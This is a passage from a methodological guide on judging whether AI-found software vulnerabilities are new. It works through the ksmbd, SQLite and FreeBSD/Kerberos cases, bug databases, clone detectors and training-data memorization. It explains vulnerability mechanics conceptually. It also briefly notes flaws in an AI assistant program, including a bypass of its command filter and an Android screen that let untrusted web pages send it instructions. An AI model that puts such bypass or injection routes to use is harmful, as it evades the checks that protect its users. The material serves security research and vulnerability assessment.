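Judging by these descriptions, the two bugs are at step 3, which means the same component but a different fault. MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025) supports this reading. The logoff bug depends on a race, meaning unlucky timing between two threads, but according to the entry's severity notes, the Kerberos bug doesn't.

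Yet the Kerberos code also had the timing problem. Heelan's first Kerberos patch only cleared the address after the release. When he read o3's report, he realised this wasn't enough, because the logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable. In the message for a second Kerberos patch, Heelan notes that another thread could use the record after its release but before the program clears the address. Measured from this leftover fault, the logoff bug is at step 2, the same faulty assumption in different code. But Heelan recognised the fault only because of o3's report, so nobody could have put it in the prompt as a known bug.

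CVE-2025-37778, the Kerberos bug, was the answer Heelan hoped to get, not a designated seed, and he left it out of the instructions. In *system_prompt_uafs.prompt*, he tells the model to look for addresses that still point to released memory, which reveals the type of fault. In *ksmbd_explainer.prompt*, he describes how the server is organised and adds that "concurrent processing is possible", which is a mild hint towards timing problems. He doesn't name a known bug or describe a fix in either file. The code did contain the Kerberos bug, but the model would have had to find it there before using it as a starting point.

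These are the files for the smaller test. The list of files in Shenlong's *CVE-2025-37899 PoC*, an archived copy of Heelan's materials, includes the session-setup prompts and two sample reports on the Kerberos bug, but nothing labelled as coming from the larger test. According to the background file, the code covers session setup, so Heelan may well have changed that file for the larger test.

The code also contained earlier fixes. Jeon, in *ksmbd*, describes a fix for an earlier race between logging off and setting up a session. It added a lock around the line that marks a session as expired, and a count of the session's users that keeps the session in memory while it is in use. The logoff code that Heelan quotes has that lock, and according to o3's report, the server counts the users of a session but doesn't do the same for the user record inside it. So o3 could have benefited from the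 old fix without knowing about the bug. The report doesn't mention the earlier race, which may be closer to the new bug than the Kerberos one is.

When Heelan ran his larger test, the fix for the Kerberos bug was probably visible as a code change, but the bug had no CVE record yet, so whether it was public depends on what counts as public. Heelan (2025), in *ksmbd*, dated his first patch 7 April, and the kernel developer Steve French committed Heelan's change on 15 April, though a commit date doesn't prove when outsiders could first see the change. According to MITRE's record, the CVE entry appeared on 1 May. Heelan doesn't date the larger test, but it must fall between o3's release in mid-April and 25 April, when French committed Heelan's fix for the logoff bug. The logoff bug got its own entry on 20 May, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025).

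The system's starting point remains unknown. It probably wasn't the Kerberos bug, because the run that reported the logoff bug hadn't reported the Kerberos one. A commenter on Heelan's post found it unsurprising that the two bugs were related. The test conditions may be enough to explain why they were related, since Heelan had asked for one type of fault in a server where many functions use the same user record.

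### What the log can leave out

A log shows what the system opened and wrote, but it may not show what the model recalled from training. In Google Project Zero's work on SQLite, the agent often used `generate_series` without looking it up, and the team remarked that it seemed to know far more about SQLite than they did. A model that can recall a little-used table this way could presumably recall an old bug too, and the log would not show where the idea came from.

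A final report such as o3's is weaker evidence than a full log, because the model can explain why the bug is real without mentioning what first led it to the code. A full log can omit this too, so "none shown" is a better entry than "none" even when a reviewer has read every line.

It can also be a mistake to assume that a model used a bug because it had seen it in training or during the run. People, too, can fail to use what they know. Heelan had relied on shared sessions to trigger an earlier ksmbd vulnerability, but he didn't think of them when he wrote his first Kerberos patch.

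A team can test whether a seed mattered by running the system again without it and comparing how often the system finds the bug. If the system rarely finds the bug, this takes many runs. Suppose it finds the bug in 1% of runs, with or without the seed. A batch of 100 runs without the seed would miss the bug about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the team might wrongly conclude that the seed was essential. With 300 runs, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%. Even a large experiment tests only the effect of showing the seed in the prompt, because the model may have memorized the same bug in training.

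## Decide which bugs count as known, to whom and on what date

To calculate a nearest-known distance, a reviewer needs the reference set K. No single list contains every known bug, so the reviewer has to combine several sources. The reviewer also has to decide whose knowledge counts and choose a cutoff date.

### What each source contains

| Source | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
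| CVE list | Vulnerabilities in all kinds of software, each with a short description | Silent fixes and bugs that are still private |
| NVD (National Vulnerability Database) | Every CVE record, some with extra details | The same bugs, plus the extra details for many records |
| OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) | Records from many open-source databases | Most closed-source software |
| GitHub advisories | Vulnerabilities in open-source packages, and copies of NVD records | Bugs that nobody reported to GitHub or the NVD |
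| Project trackers | Bug reports, including faults that nobody recognised as security problems | Reports the developers keep private |
| Fuzzing trackers | Crashes from automated testing, with or without a fix | Faults that don't crash the program, and often the root cause |
| Mailing lists | Early reports, patches and arguments about them | Anything people discussed on private lists |
| Commit histories | Every public code change, including silent fixes | Often any sign that a change repairs a vulnerability |

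The CVE list is the usual place to start, and it is growing fast. *SoK*, a preprint by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), reports 89,749 records for January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. October alone had 16,949, or nearly 550 a day, so two reviewers who download the list a week apart will have noticeably different reference sets.

The NVD, run by the US standards agency NIST, copies every CVE record. NIST used to try to add details such as severity scores and product lists to all of them. In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would do so only for priority records and would move its backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. A reviewer who filters the NVD by product may therefore miss records whose details NIST never filled in, so it is safer to search the text of the CVE records as well.

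OSV's *Data sources* explains that OSV combines several databases, including those for Python, Go, Rust and several Linux distributions. A reviewer can search it by package version or commit, which helps when the found bug's code comes from a known release. The number of records is a poor guide to the number of bugs. Between copies of OSV's *Vulnerability Database* from 27 August and 8 September 2026, the total rose from 854,089 to 2,642,475. Almost three-quarters of the increase came from one supplier of software packages, Chainguard, whose records rose from 10,147 to 1,304,794. That is too many for twelve days of new bugs, so most of the new records presumably repeat known bugs for many packages. A reviewer should therefore group records by the underlying defect.

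GitHub staff check some of the entries in their advisory database and match them to software packages. For *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), Segal, Segal and colleagues downloaded 35,774 of these reviewed advisories on 23 September 2026, including 10,492 from that year. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026), which covers 2019 to 2025, only 8.2% of 288,604 advisories were reviewed. About two-thirds of the reviewed ones came from the NVD, so adding GitHub's advisories to a set of CVE records adds fewer new bugs than the number of advisories.

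Fuzzing trackers contain many bugs that the other databases lack. OSV had 4,060 records from Google's OSS-Fuzz in September 2026, while the CyberGym paper credits OSS-Fuzz with over 13,000 vulnerabilities. The two figures may count different things, but a search of OSV alone could well miss thousands of crashes. Some bugs also have a public report long before a fix. According to Lbath and colleagues, syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel, reported 8,387 bugs between 2019 and 2023, and developers fixed only 26% of them within 90 days. A reviewer who collects only fixes would miss the rest until developers fixed them.

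### Silent fixes and related projects

A silent fix belongs in K even if it has no CVE number, because anyone who reads the commit can see the check that the developers added. If the Ghostscript fix that Claude Opus 4.6 worked from had no CVE number, a reference set made only of CVE records would omit it.

Finding these fixes is hard because most commits have nothing to do with security. Researchers have built tools to recognise silent security patches, but *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) notes that these tools don't connect the commits they pick out to a particular vulnerability. The reviewer still has to work out what was wrong in the old code. The reviewer can define K as every fault that a public commit to the project repaired before a given date, without listing them all, and then read only the commits that a search brings up.

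K should also cover ancestor projects, which the code was copied from, and sibling projects, which copied from the same ancestor. Suppose the photo program began as a copy of an older program whose developers have since added the missing check to `read_title`. The photo program's own tracker may not mention the fault, but the older program's commit history shows how to repair it.

Copies of whole libraries cause the same problem. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) describes a flaw in SQLite and lists several Siemens products as affected. Someone who reports that flaw in one of those products has rediscovered the SQLite bug, but a reference set limited to bugs in Siemens code wouldn't contain it.

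### Known to whom

In most novelty claims, "known" means known to the public. A bug is known in this sense if an outsider could have read about it in an advisory, an open tracker or a commit by the chosen date.

The maintainers, who look after a program's code, often know about a bug much earlier. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' reports to software makers. In a sample of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. AI systems have added to the number of private reports. By November 2026, according to the same paper, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165 of them. Anyone else who reports one of the remaining bugs may be sending a duplicate, with no public sign that the maintainers already know about it.

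Outsiders usually can't list all the bugs that maintainers know about. For example, under an older edition of the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the kernel's security team treats information sent to its private list as confidential forever, even after the fix is public. The practical solution is to ask the maintainers whether they already knew about the bug and, if so, when they learned of it.

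Attackers' knowledge is even harder to establish. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that it has reliable evidence attackers have exploited. Lbath and colleagues looked at bugs that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE records. In each year since 2022, CISA had listed 24% to 30% of these bugs on or before the day the record appeared, so at least one attacker knew each of them by then. The catalogue includes only bugs that somebody noticed being exploited. Nobody can compile a full list of the bugs attackers know, so a reviewer can record evidence that an attacker knew a particular bug but can't measure distance from everything attackers know.

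A bug may also be known to the model through training. A reviewer can usually establish only that the information was public early enough to be in the training data. The model may never have seen it or may have retained nothing useful, and the developer could have trained on private material that outsiders can't check. Bugs made public before the knowledge cutoff are therefore a rough stand-in for what the model might have learned.

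### The SQLite bug that attackers knew first

CVE-2025-6965, a flaw in SQLite, was already known to some people but not others when Google's Big Sleep found it. Google announced the discovery in July 2025, and *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) calls the flaw "known only to threat actors". A Google spokesperson told The Record, in *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, that Google's threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day but couldn't immediately identify the vulnerability. The group passed limited indicators to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw.

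By this account, at least one attacker already knew about the bug, though the public did not. Calling it "previously unknown" would hide that difference. Google declined to name the attackers or describe the indicators, so outsiders can't check the claim. It is also hard to show that only attackers knew about the bug, since another researcher could have known and kept quiet.

The indicators also matter for the seed entries, because they may have directed Big Sleep to SQLite or even to a particular part of it. Joyce (2025), in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news*, says that a human doing the same job would have had to read two versions of the source code. This suggests that Big Sleep may have compared versions, in which case a code change could have been its seed. Without the prompt or the log, both seed entries should be "unknown".

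MITRE's record lists Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". It also shows that the bug became public on 27 June 2025, but the CVE record appeared on 15 July. If another system had reported the same bug on 5 July, a reviewer using only CVE records would have called it new, even though it had been public for eight days.

### Several finders during one embargo

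An embargo is a period in which the finder and the maintainers keep a bug private while they prepare a fix. It works best if nobody else is likely to find the bug in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year.

By contrast, in an April 2026 post to the public oss-security mailing list, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026) wrote that his team at Red Hat was receiving reports of the same issue from several independent groups using language models, all within the embargo period. The kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) replied the next day that the Linux kernel was getting duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

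The kernel project soon changed its rules. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed treating any security bug that AI finds as public (quoted in Peisach, 2026, *Documentation*). Tarreau (2026) then drafted a rule that people who use AI assistance to identify a bug must treat it as public, though they shouldn't publicly share the input that triggers it. The Linux kernel documentation now contains this rule and justifies it by the security team's experience that such bugs surface among several researchers at once, often on the same day.

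ROI AI, a vendor on the list, disagreed. It said that it had reported about a dozen bugs to one major project and that nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026) thought this proved little, partly because many maintainers no longer reply to bad AI-generated reports. Neither side said what share of AI-found bugs are duplicates.

One benchmark suggests that different finders often find different bugs. In DEEPBINARY, described in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, seven models searched the same twelve targets. They found 70 distinct defects that still crashed a Windows build nine months newer, but only 16 of these were found by more than one model. Each model had only one run per target, so more runs might well have increased the overlap. Overlap may also be higher among the reports maintainers receive, since they hear from many more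 than seven finders.

The kernel's rule is a sensible way to handle a report, but it doesn't determine which bugs belong in K. Suppose two groups report the missing check in `read_caption` a day apart, before any fix is public. For the maintainers, the second report is a duplicate, and its distance from the set of bugs they know is 0. But the bug still isn't in the public set, and adding it because the maintainers "treat it as public" would hide the fact that both groups may have found it independently.

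### The discovery date and the knowledge cutoff

A reviewer who wants to know whether a bug was new to the public should count everything that was public before the discovery date. If there is a log, that date is the day the successful hypothesis first appears in it. Otherwise, it is the earliest date on which the team can show that it had the finding, such as the date it reported the bug to the maintainers. The date of a later paper or blog post is a bad choice because, after the developers fixed the bug, other people may have found related bugs that were not known when the system made its discovery.

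The reviewer uses the knowledge cutoff to judge whether the model could have learned about the bug in training. According to the developer, the training data contains nothing from after this date, so the reviewer includes only what was public by then. A bug that became public between the cutoff and the discovery date counts as known to the public but shouldn't have been in the training data. The system could still have read about it during the run if it had internet access or a recent copy of the commit history.

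Suppose a model with a cutoff of 1 March finds the missing check in `read_caption` on 1 June. An advisory for `read_title`, which was written separately, appeared on 15 January. A programmer had copied `read_caption` from `read_author`, which the developers fixed in a public commit on 10 April. The CVE record for the `read_author` bug didn't appear until 20 June.

| What K contains | Nearest known bug | Distance |
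|---|---|---|
| Everything public before the discovery date | `read_author` | 1 |
| Only advisories and CVE records from before the discovery date | `read_title` | 2 |
| Everything public by the knowledge cutoff | `read_title` | 2 |

On 1 June, someone reading recent commits could have found the `read_caption` bug by starting from the `read_author` bug. The model couldn't have learned of the `read_author` bug in training if its stated cutoff is right, but it could have learned of the `read_title` bug. If a claim gives only "distance 2", readers can't tell which of these facts it describes.

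The reviewer should also date each member of K from the earliest day an outsider could have seen the bug, and record the evidence for that date. For a silent fix, this is the day the commit became visible, not the date written in the commit.

Training cutoffs are often less exact than they look. Some developers give only a month, and others publish no cutoff. Counting bugs through the end of the month, or through the model's release date if no cutoff is published, may include some that weren't in the training data, but it is less likely to leave out one that was.

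### Dating fixes in the Windows kernel

DEEPBINARY shows how to apply a cutoff when no public commit history exists. Its twelve targets are parts of the Windows kernel from a build dated 9 December 2025. The prompt named the target and the build but gave no known bug, type of fault or place to start, so the findings have no seed distance. The agents also had no internet access, so they could know about an existing fix only from training.

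Because the source code is closed, the team compared the compiled programs before and after each security update from January to September 2026. A language model picked out changed functions that might contain a fix, and an agent traced each one to the vulnerability it closed. The team checked the results by hand and ended up with 228 fixes, each with the date it became public. This method can find fixes the vendor never announced, much as reading commits can in open-source code.

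The team then identified which update, if any, stopped each finding's proof of concept from working. It flagged the finding if that update was public by the model's knowledge cutoff. For the three models without a published cutoff, it used the date the developer released the model's weights. Of 248 findings, 27 (11%) could reflect a fix the model had seen. One of the 27 had no matched fix, but the team included it as a precaution because an update from before the model's release had stopped its proof of concept.

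A flag doesn't mean that the model remembered the fix. The model could also have known about an unflagged bug, if somebody described it in public before Microsoft repaired it. Even a bug that still crashes the September build may have been in Microsoft's private tracker for months.

The team also looked for signs of memory by comparing how often models found bugs fixed before and after their cutoffs. Models that recalled fixes should do better on the earlier bugs. For the four models with published cutoffs, the odds of finding a bug (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it) were 0.92 times as high for bugs fixed after the cutoff as for bugs fixed before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 1.83. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the cutoff made no difference.

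The interval is wide. If a model finds 20% of the bugs fixed after its cutoff (odds of 0.25), a ratio of 0.92 means it finds about 21% of those fixed before the cutoff. A ratio of 0.46 means it finds about 35%, a large advantage that memory could explain, and a ratio of 1.83 means it finds only about 12%. The data are compatible with all three ratios, so the result isn't evidence that training exposure had no effect.

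The interval is wide partly because 171 of the 228 fixes came after every published cutoff, leaving at most 57 from before any model's cutoff. The two groups may also differ in difficulty. If other researchers found the easier bugs first, Microsoft may have fixed those first, and models would do better on them even without memorization.

These tests look for fixes to the bug a model found, although some updates blocked the proof of concept without repairing the reported defect. They don't measure distance to similar bugs. The 228 fixes also exclude anything Microsoft repaired before the December 2025 build, including many of the older bugs a model is most likely to have read about in training. An unflagged finding could share a faulty assumption with a 2023 bug in the same driver, which would put it at step 2. To find out, the team would have to compare each finding with older Windows bugs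 and relevant bugs from other systems.

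## Search for known bugs in copied and related code

When programmers copy code, they copy its bugs too, and fixing the original doesn't fix the copies. A reviewer looking for the nearest known bug should therefore start with code that shares a history with the faulty function. Most known bugs at steps 0 and 1 are in such code, and the reviewer can look for them without judging whether two unrelated programs contain the same mistake.

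### The first search pass

The reviewer first reads the commits that changed the faulty function, looking for earlier security fixes, including silent ones, and for the commit that introduced the fault. If a later change undid an earlier fix for the fault, the found bug is an old one that has come back, and the search can stop at step 0.

Next, the reviewer looks at the function's other callers and its siblings. Callers matter because the missing check may belong in the code that calls the function, as it may have in Ghostscript. Siblings are functions that do the same job on other data, like `read_title` and `read_author`, or in another part of the system. For example, an operating system may have one version of a routine for its kernel, the core that controls the machine, and another for ordinary programs.

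The third task is to find out where the code came from. The copyright header at the top of a file often survives copying, because many licences require people to keep it. The import commit, which first added the file to the project, may also name the source. But developers can rewrite everything beneath a header, so the reviewer still has to compare the functions.

After finding the code's origin, the reviewer lists related code, including the upstream project, forks of the same code, and copies bundled in other products. Searching for an unusual phrase from the header or an odd constant from the function can turn up related code that nobody documented.

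Finally, the reviewer searches past advisories for each relative. This step comes last because the reviewer must search by the relative's own product, file and function names, which may differ from those in the found bug's code. The reviewer also checks revised advisories, since the first fix may have been incomplete.

The search should continue after a match at step 1, because another relative may have the same defect on record. It can end early only after a match at step 0, because no match can be closer.

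### Finding copies automatically

Comparing functions by hand is slow when a program has thousands of them. Vulnerable-clone detectors automate the work by reducing each function to a fingerprint and comparing that fingerprint with those of known vulnerable functions.

VUDDY, which researchers at Korea University published in 2017, shows the basic method. It first removes comments and spacing, then replaces the names of variables, data types and called functions with general labels. Take two lines that use `memcpy`, a standard C function for copying a given number of bytes:

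- `memcpy(title, data, title_len);`
- `memcpy(author, input, n);`

If all the names are local variables, both lines become something like `funccall(lvar,lvar,lvar);`. VUDDY then stores the length of the whole normalised function and its hash, a short code that almost any change to the text would alter. Two functions match only if they have the same length and hash. The database holds functions as they were before a security fix. A repaired function has extra or different lines and therefore a different hash, so VUDDY doesn't report it.

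Looking up a hash is fast, but it misses a vulnerable copy if even one line has been added. Inserting a debugging message into `read_author`, or reordering two of its statements, changes the hash but leaves the bug in place.

MOVERY, a 2022 detector from the same university, was a response to this weakness. It traces how data and control pass between lines of code to identify the lines that matter to the vulnerability and those that matter to the fix. It then reports functions that still contain the first group but not the second. To allow for code that changed before anyone discovered the bug, it also examines the oldest vulnerable version of the function. In a test on ten popular programs, its developers reported 415 vulnerable copies, with a precision of 96% (the share of reports that were right) and a recall of 96% (the share of real copies found). The recall figure is less certain because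 nobody has a complete list of the vulnerable copies in ten large programs.

AntMan, a detector from 2025, also tracks how data passes between functions. This helps when a fault and its fix involve several functions, or when somebody has split one function in two. Copies rewritten with different control flow or translated into another language are harder to recognise, because little of the original text or structure remains.

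Detectors can also raise false alarms. Suppose a program contains a copy of `read_author`, but its developers reject long names earlier, when the program first opens the file. The function still looks vulnerable because the check isn't where the original fix put it. Someone has to trace the data to see that a long name can no longer reach the copy operation.

These tools usually start from known bugs and scan a program for copies. A reviewer with a found bug needs to do the reverse, by fingerprinting the faulty function and looking it up in a database of old vulnerable functions. A match is useful, but finding none may only mean that the database lacks the right function. Old fixes that developers published as text in an advisory are easy to miss.

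### FreeBSD and MIT Kerberos

CVE-2026-4747 is one of the best-known bugs credited to an AI system, and a closely related bug had been public since 2007. The FreeBSD operating system project published an advisory for CVE-2026-4747 on 26 March 2026, crediting it to "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" (FreeBSD, 2026). In their April post, Carlini and colleagues attribute the discovery to Claude Mythos Preview.

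The fault is in code that authenticates remote procedure calls, which are requests for another computer to do something, such as read a file. FreeBSD's network file server can use a protocol called RPCSEC_GSS for this. To check the signature on a request, the server rebuilds the start of the message in a 128-byte buffer. According to Carlini and colleagues, fixed fields take up the first 32 bytes, which leaves 96 for the credential, the data that identifies the client. The code copies the credential into the buffer without checking that it fits, and the only earlier length check allows credentials of up to about 400 bytes.

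A reviewer who follows the search pass quickly finds a known bug in the same kernel file. FreeBSD's history of the file lists 80 changes. One of them, from October 2024, is part of a fix for a bug that let the kernel read user records before their groups were filled in. That is a different fault in the same component, so the nearest-known distance is at most 3.

The faulty function also has a counterpart in a library for ordinary programs. The 2026 advisory covers both versions, and FreeBSD fixed the kernel file and made a matching change to the library. The library version doesn't lower the nearest-known distance because it is part of the same new report, which K excludes.

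The kernel file and its sibling in the library both have a copyright header from 2000 that names the University of Michigan and the programmer Dug Song. According to FreeBSD's history, Doug Rabson imported the library version on 6 August 2008 in the commit *Add an implementation of the RPCSEC_GSS authentication protocol for RPC*. His commit message describes the code as based on "an old implementation from the University of Michigan", with many changes of his own. He added the kernel version on 3 November.

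The same header appears in a file from MIT Kerberos, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's version of the Kerberos login system. FreeBSD and MIT Kerberos both took code from Michigan, so FreeBSD's copy did not necessarily come from MIT. A reviewer who checked only the project named in the import message might miss MIT's advisories.

That would be a serious omission. Yu (2007), in *MITKRB5-SA-2007-006*, announced a buffer overflow in MIT's version on 4 September 2007, eleven months before the FreeBSD import. The bug is CVE-2007-3999. Its details, which come from the revised advisory by MIT (2007) and from the vulnerability entries, line up closely with those of the FreeBSD bug:

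| | MIT Kerberos | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2007-3999 | CVE-2026-4747 |
| Function | `svcauth_gss_validate` | `svc_rpc_gss_validate` |
| Buffer | 128 bytes | 128 bytes |
| Earlier limit on the credential | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Missing check | Whether the credential fits in the buffer | The same |
| Weakness class | CWE-119 | CWE-121 |
| Correct fix published | 5 September 2007 | 26 March 2026 |

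The records are harder to connect than the functions because the products, function names and weakness classes all differ. The classes here come from copies of the entries kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. INCIBE's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) uses CWE-119, a broad class of buffer errors, while its *CVE-2026-4747* (2026) uses CWE-121, the narrower class for overflows on the stack, a program's working memory for function calls. A search for FreeBSD bugs of class CWE-121 would miss the Kerberos entry, but a text search for "RPCSEC_GSS" would find both.

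MIT's advisory and the NVD's text, as INCIBE reproduces it, both list Kerberos versions 1.4 to 1.6.2 as vulnerable.

### The first Kerberos fix

MIT's first patch still allowed an overflow of 32 bytes, according to the revised advisory. The fixed fields take up exactly 32 bytes, so the first check presumably compared the credential's length with the whole 128-byte buffer without subtracting the space those fields used.

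The second patch includes those fields. It rounds the credential's length up to a multiple of 4, adds 32 and rejects the request if the total is more than 128. A 96-byte credential just fits, since 96 + 32 = 128. A 97-byte credential rounds up to 100, for a total of 132, so the server rejects the request.

CVE-2007-4743 records this flaw in the first fix. OSV's *CVE-2007-4743* (2007) describes the original patch as failing to check the buffer length correctly "in some environments and architectures". Packet Storm's *CVE-2007-4743* shows that Debian, a Linux distribution, issued a second advisory because the first patch was insufficient in some environments. On the working scale, the leftover flaw is at step 1 from CVE-2007-3999 because it is part of a fault that the fix left open.

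Anyone who had copied MIT's first patch into FreeBSD would have copied its mistake. A reviewer comparing fixes should therefore use the revised version, and should check whether FreeBSD's 2026 fix also allows for the fixed fields. MIT's second patch and FreeBSD's kernel fix each add nine lines to the function's file and remove one, but the reviewer still has to read both, because equal line counts don't show that the two checks do the same thing.

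### Where the pair belongs on the scale

The FreeBSD bug is at step 1 from CVE-2007-3999, because the two functions almost certainly inherited the same faulty code. They do the same job with the same buffer size and the same missing check. A third relative, the separate package librpcsecgss, also had the bug, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) lists fixes for it alongside those for Kerberos. A fault already in the Michigan code is a much simpler explanation than several projects each introducing it. However, the headers show only that the files have a common origin. If two programmers added the same fault later, the pair would be at step 2. Reading the original Michigan file would show whether the fault was already there.

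There is also a case for step 0, because the SQLite bug in Siemens products is still the SQLite bug. FreeBSD's version of the Michigan code is a modified fork with its own function names, and it needed its own fix, so the bugs in the two are separate defects, although one might argue for step 0 there too.

By the same test, FreeBSD's kernel and library bugs are two defects, since each file needed its own change, but FreeBSD gave them a single CVE number. This is another reason to compare the code and the fixes before relying on the number of CVEs.

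CVE-2007-4743 can also be placed at step 1 from the FreeBSD bug, because it concerns the same inherited code. This ties it with CVE-2007-3999, but CVE-2007-3999 is the better one to name in a claim because, as in the FreeBSD bug, the check on the remaining space was missing altogether.

The choice of cutoff date makes no difference here, because the Kerberos bug was public long before both the discovery and any plausible knowledge cutoff for the model. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a critical blog post, puts the discovery between 24 February 2026, when Anthropic staff could first use the model, and the March advisory. The Kerberos bug had been public for more than 18 years by then.

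The designated seed is "none", because Carlini and colleagues gave the model no bug to start from. Their account of the discovery doesn't include the run's log, so the seed actually used is "unknown".

### The dispute over retrieval

Because of the close match with Kerberos, critics have questioned whether the model discovered anything. flyingpenguin argues that both functions descend from the Michigan code, that MIT published its fix in 2007, and that the fix was in the model's training data. The post concludes that the discovery was "actually just retrieval".

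The common origin and the 2007 fix are well documented, and the nearest-known distance of 1 supports the complaint that the flaw wasn't new in kind. But closeness alone doesn't establish how the model found the bug. "Retrieval" is the right word only if the training data contained the Kerberos advisory or patch, the model retained enough of it to be useful, and that memory led it to suspect the FreeBSD function. "Just retrieval" also requires that the model wouldn't have found the bug by reading the code.

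The first of these premises is likely, since many websites have copies of the advisory and a large training set would probably contain at least one. But the post asserts the premise without evidence about the training data, which outsiders can't inspect.

A footnote by Carlini and colleagues gives some indirect support for the second premise. They acknowledge that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published walkthroughs when they asked it to work on known Linux vulnerabilities, so it can recall detailed material about some old bugs. But their example is a vulnerability from 2024, and a model may remember a recent, widely discussed bug much better than an advisory from 2007.

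Nothing published establishes the third premise. The case for retrieval would be much stronger if the log showed that the model mentioned Kerberos before it suspected the missing check. Without such a mention, the case would be weaker, but retrieval would still be possible.

The model may also have had access to the 2007 fix during the run. FreeBSD's source code now includes the MIT Kerberos file, presumably with that fix. If the copy the model searched included the file, the model could have compared the repaired function with the faulty one without remembering either. That copy may not have included it, because flyingpenguin describes the target as FreeBSD 14, an older release series. A reviewer would need to know exactly which files the model could open.

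Spotting the fault did not require memory either. A careful reader can see that the buffer is 128 bytes, that the earlier check allows a credential of up to 400, and that the code never compares the two. flyingpenguin reports that the security company AISLE tested eight openly available models on the bug and that all eight detected it. The post cites this result as evidence that the bug was easy to find. But if even small models can find it by reading the code, retrieval is less necessary to explain how Mythos Preview found it.

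The result doesn't rule out retrieval, since all eight models could have learned about the Kerberos bug as well. The post also doesn't state how much code they received, which matters because detecting a missing check in a single function is far easier than finding that function in an operating system.

The critics and Anthropic disagree about how much the people running the search contributed. flyingpenguin says a person chose to point the model at the RPCSEC_GSS code. If someone had chosen that file because of the Kerberos bug, the choice would have been a strong hint. But Carlini and colleagues describe a broader search, in which the model ranked files in the FreeBSD kernel by how likely they were to contain bugs and went through hundreds of them over several hours. Carlini told the blogger by email that he had switched the search software's target from Linux to FreeBSD. By this account,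 the model still had to find the function after a person chose the operating system.

Anthropic's argument that the discovery of a previously unknown bug must be genuine doesn't rule out that the model drew on the Kerberos bug either. That bug, CVE-2007-3999, was public, and the model could have learned nearly everything it needed from it.

Carlini has since put less weight on the discovery. According to flyingpenguin, he pointed out that the FreeBSD bug appears in the part of Anthropic's post about exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the showcase was the working attack. Neither distance measures how hard it was to build that attack.

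Counts of discoveries don't show whether a flaw is related to a known bug. *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, by Fort, compares FreeBSD findings from spring 2026 and credits Anthropic and AISLE with three each. One of Anthropic's three is CVE-2026-4747, which has a related public bug from 2007 but counts the same as a flaw with no public relative.

The strongest point in the model's favour is that people had the same information and didn't use it. MIT's advisory named the faulty function and printed the fix. Rabson imported the Michigan code eleven months later, a colleague reviewed the commit, and developers went on changing the kernel file for years. The check stayed missing for more than 17 years. But perhaps nobody looked for the bug, so its survival doesn't show that it was hard to find. Carlini and colleagues suggest this when they write that models can search even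 the files that people skip because they assume somebody must have checked them already. Searching such files would have helped Mythos Preview find the bug whether or not it remembered Kerberos.

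## Search for known bugs with the same root cause in different code

The first search pass finds bugs that spread through copied code, but it can't find a bug that another programmer introduced independently, perhaps in a different language. Such a bug is at step 2 if it comes from the same faulty assumption as the AI-found bug, so it is the nearest known bug whenever the first pass finds nothing at step 0 or 1. If the first pass finds a match at step 1, a second pass can rarely find a closer one.

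In the second pass, the reviewer describes the found bug without mentioning its code, then searches the reference set K for other bugs that fit the description.

### Describing a bug without its code

The description answers four questions. For the missing length check in `read_title`, the answers are:

- **Who controls the input?** Whoever made the image file.
- **Which assumption fails?** That the text will fit in the space set aside for it.
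- **Which check is missing?** A comparison of the stated length with the size of that space.
- **Which operation goes wrong?** Copying the text into the space.

The answers contain no function names or code. If you change "image file" to "network request" and "text" to "credential", they also describe the FreeBSD bug.

The first question often decides whether there is a bug at all. INFRASCOPE, the variant-hunting system built by Dong and colleagues, reported 7 false positives, mostly because it misidentified who controlled the input or what that person was allowed to do. For example, it flagged a notebook tool for running code its user supplies, but that is the tool's purpose, and the user is normally authorized to run the code.

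Deciding how general the description should be is harder. "The program trusts its input" fits thousands of unrelated bugs, while "the title length in an image header" fits hardly any. A case study by Dong and colleagues shows how broad a description can become. They started from a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI assistant program, in which a command filter interpreted text differently from the shell that ran it. INFRASCOPE then found a second way past the command filter, missing checks on who could use a voice channel, and an Android screen that let untrusted web pages send instructions to the program. The second command flaw has much the same cause as the first. The Android flaw seems to share little beyond a missing check on who is making the request, so a stricter reviewer might not call it a variant.

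One way to decide how general to make the root-cause description is to write the repair in one sentence, such as "compare the length with the space before copying". If that repair wouldn't make sense for a candidate bug, the description was probably too general.

### Keywords and weakness classes

A keyword search takes the least effort. It works well when the same library function, protocol or operation appears in both reports, as "RPCSEC_GSS" did for FreeBSD and Kerberos. It misses reports that use other words for the same thing, so the reviewer should list synonyms for each of the four answers. For example, developers may also call a "special value" a "sentinel", "magic number" or "reserved ID".

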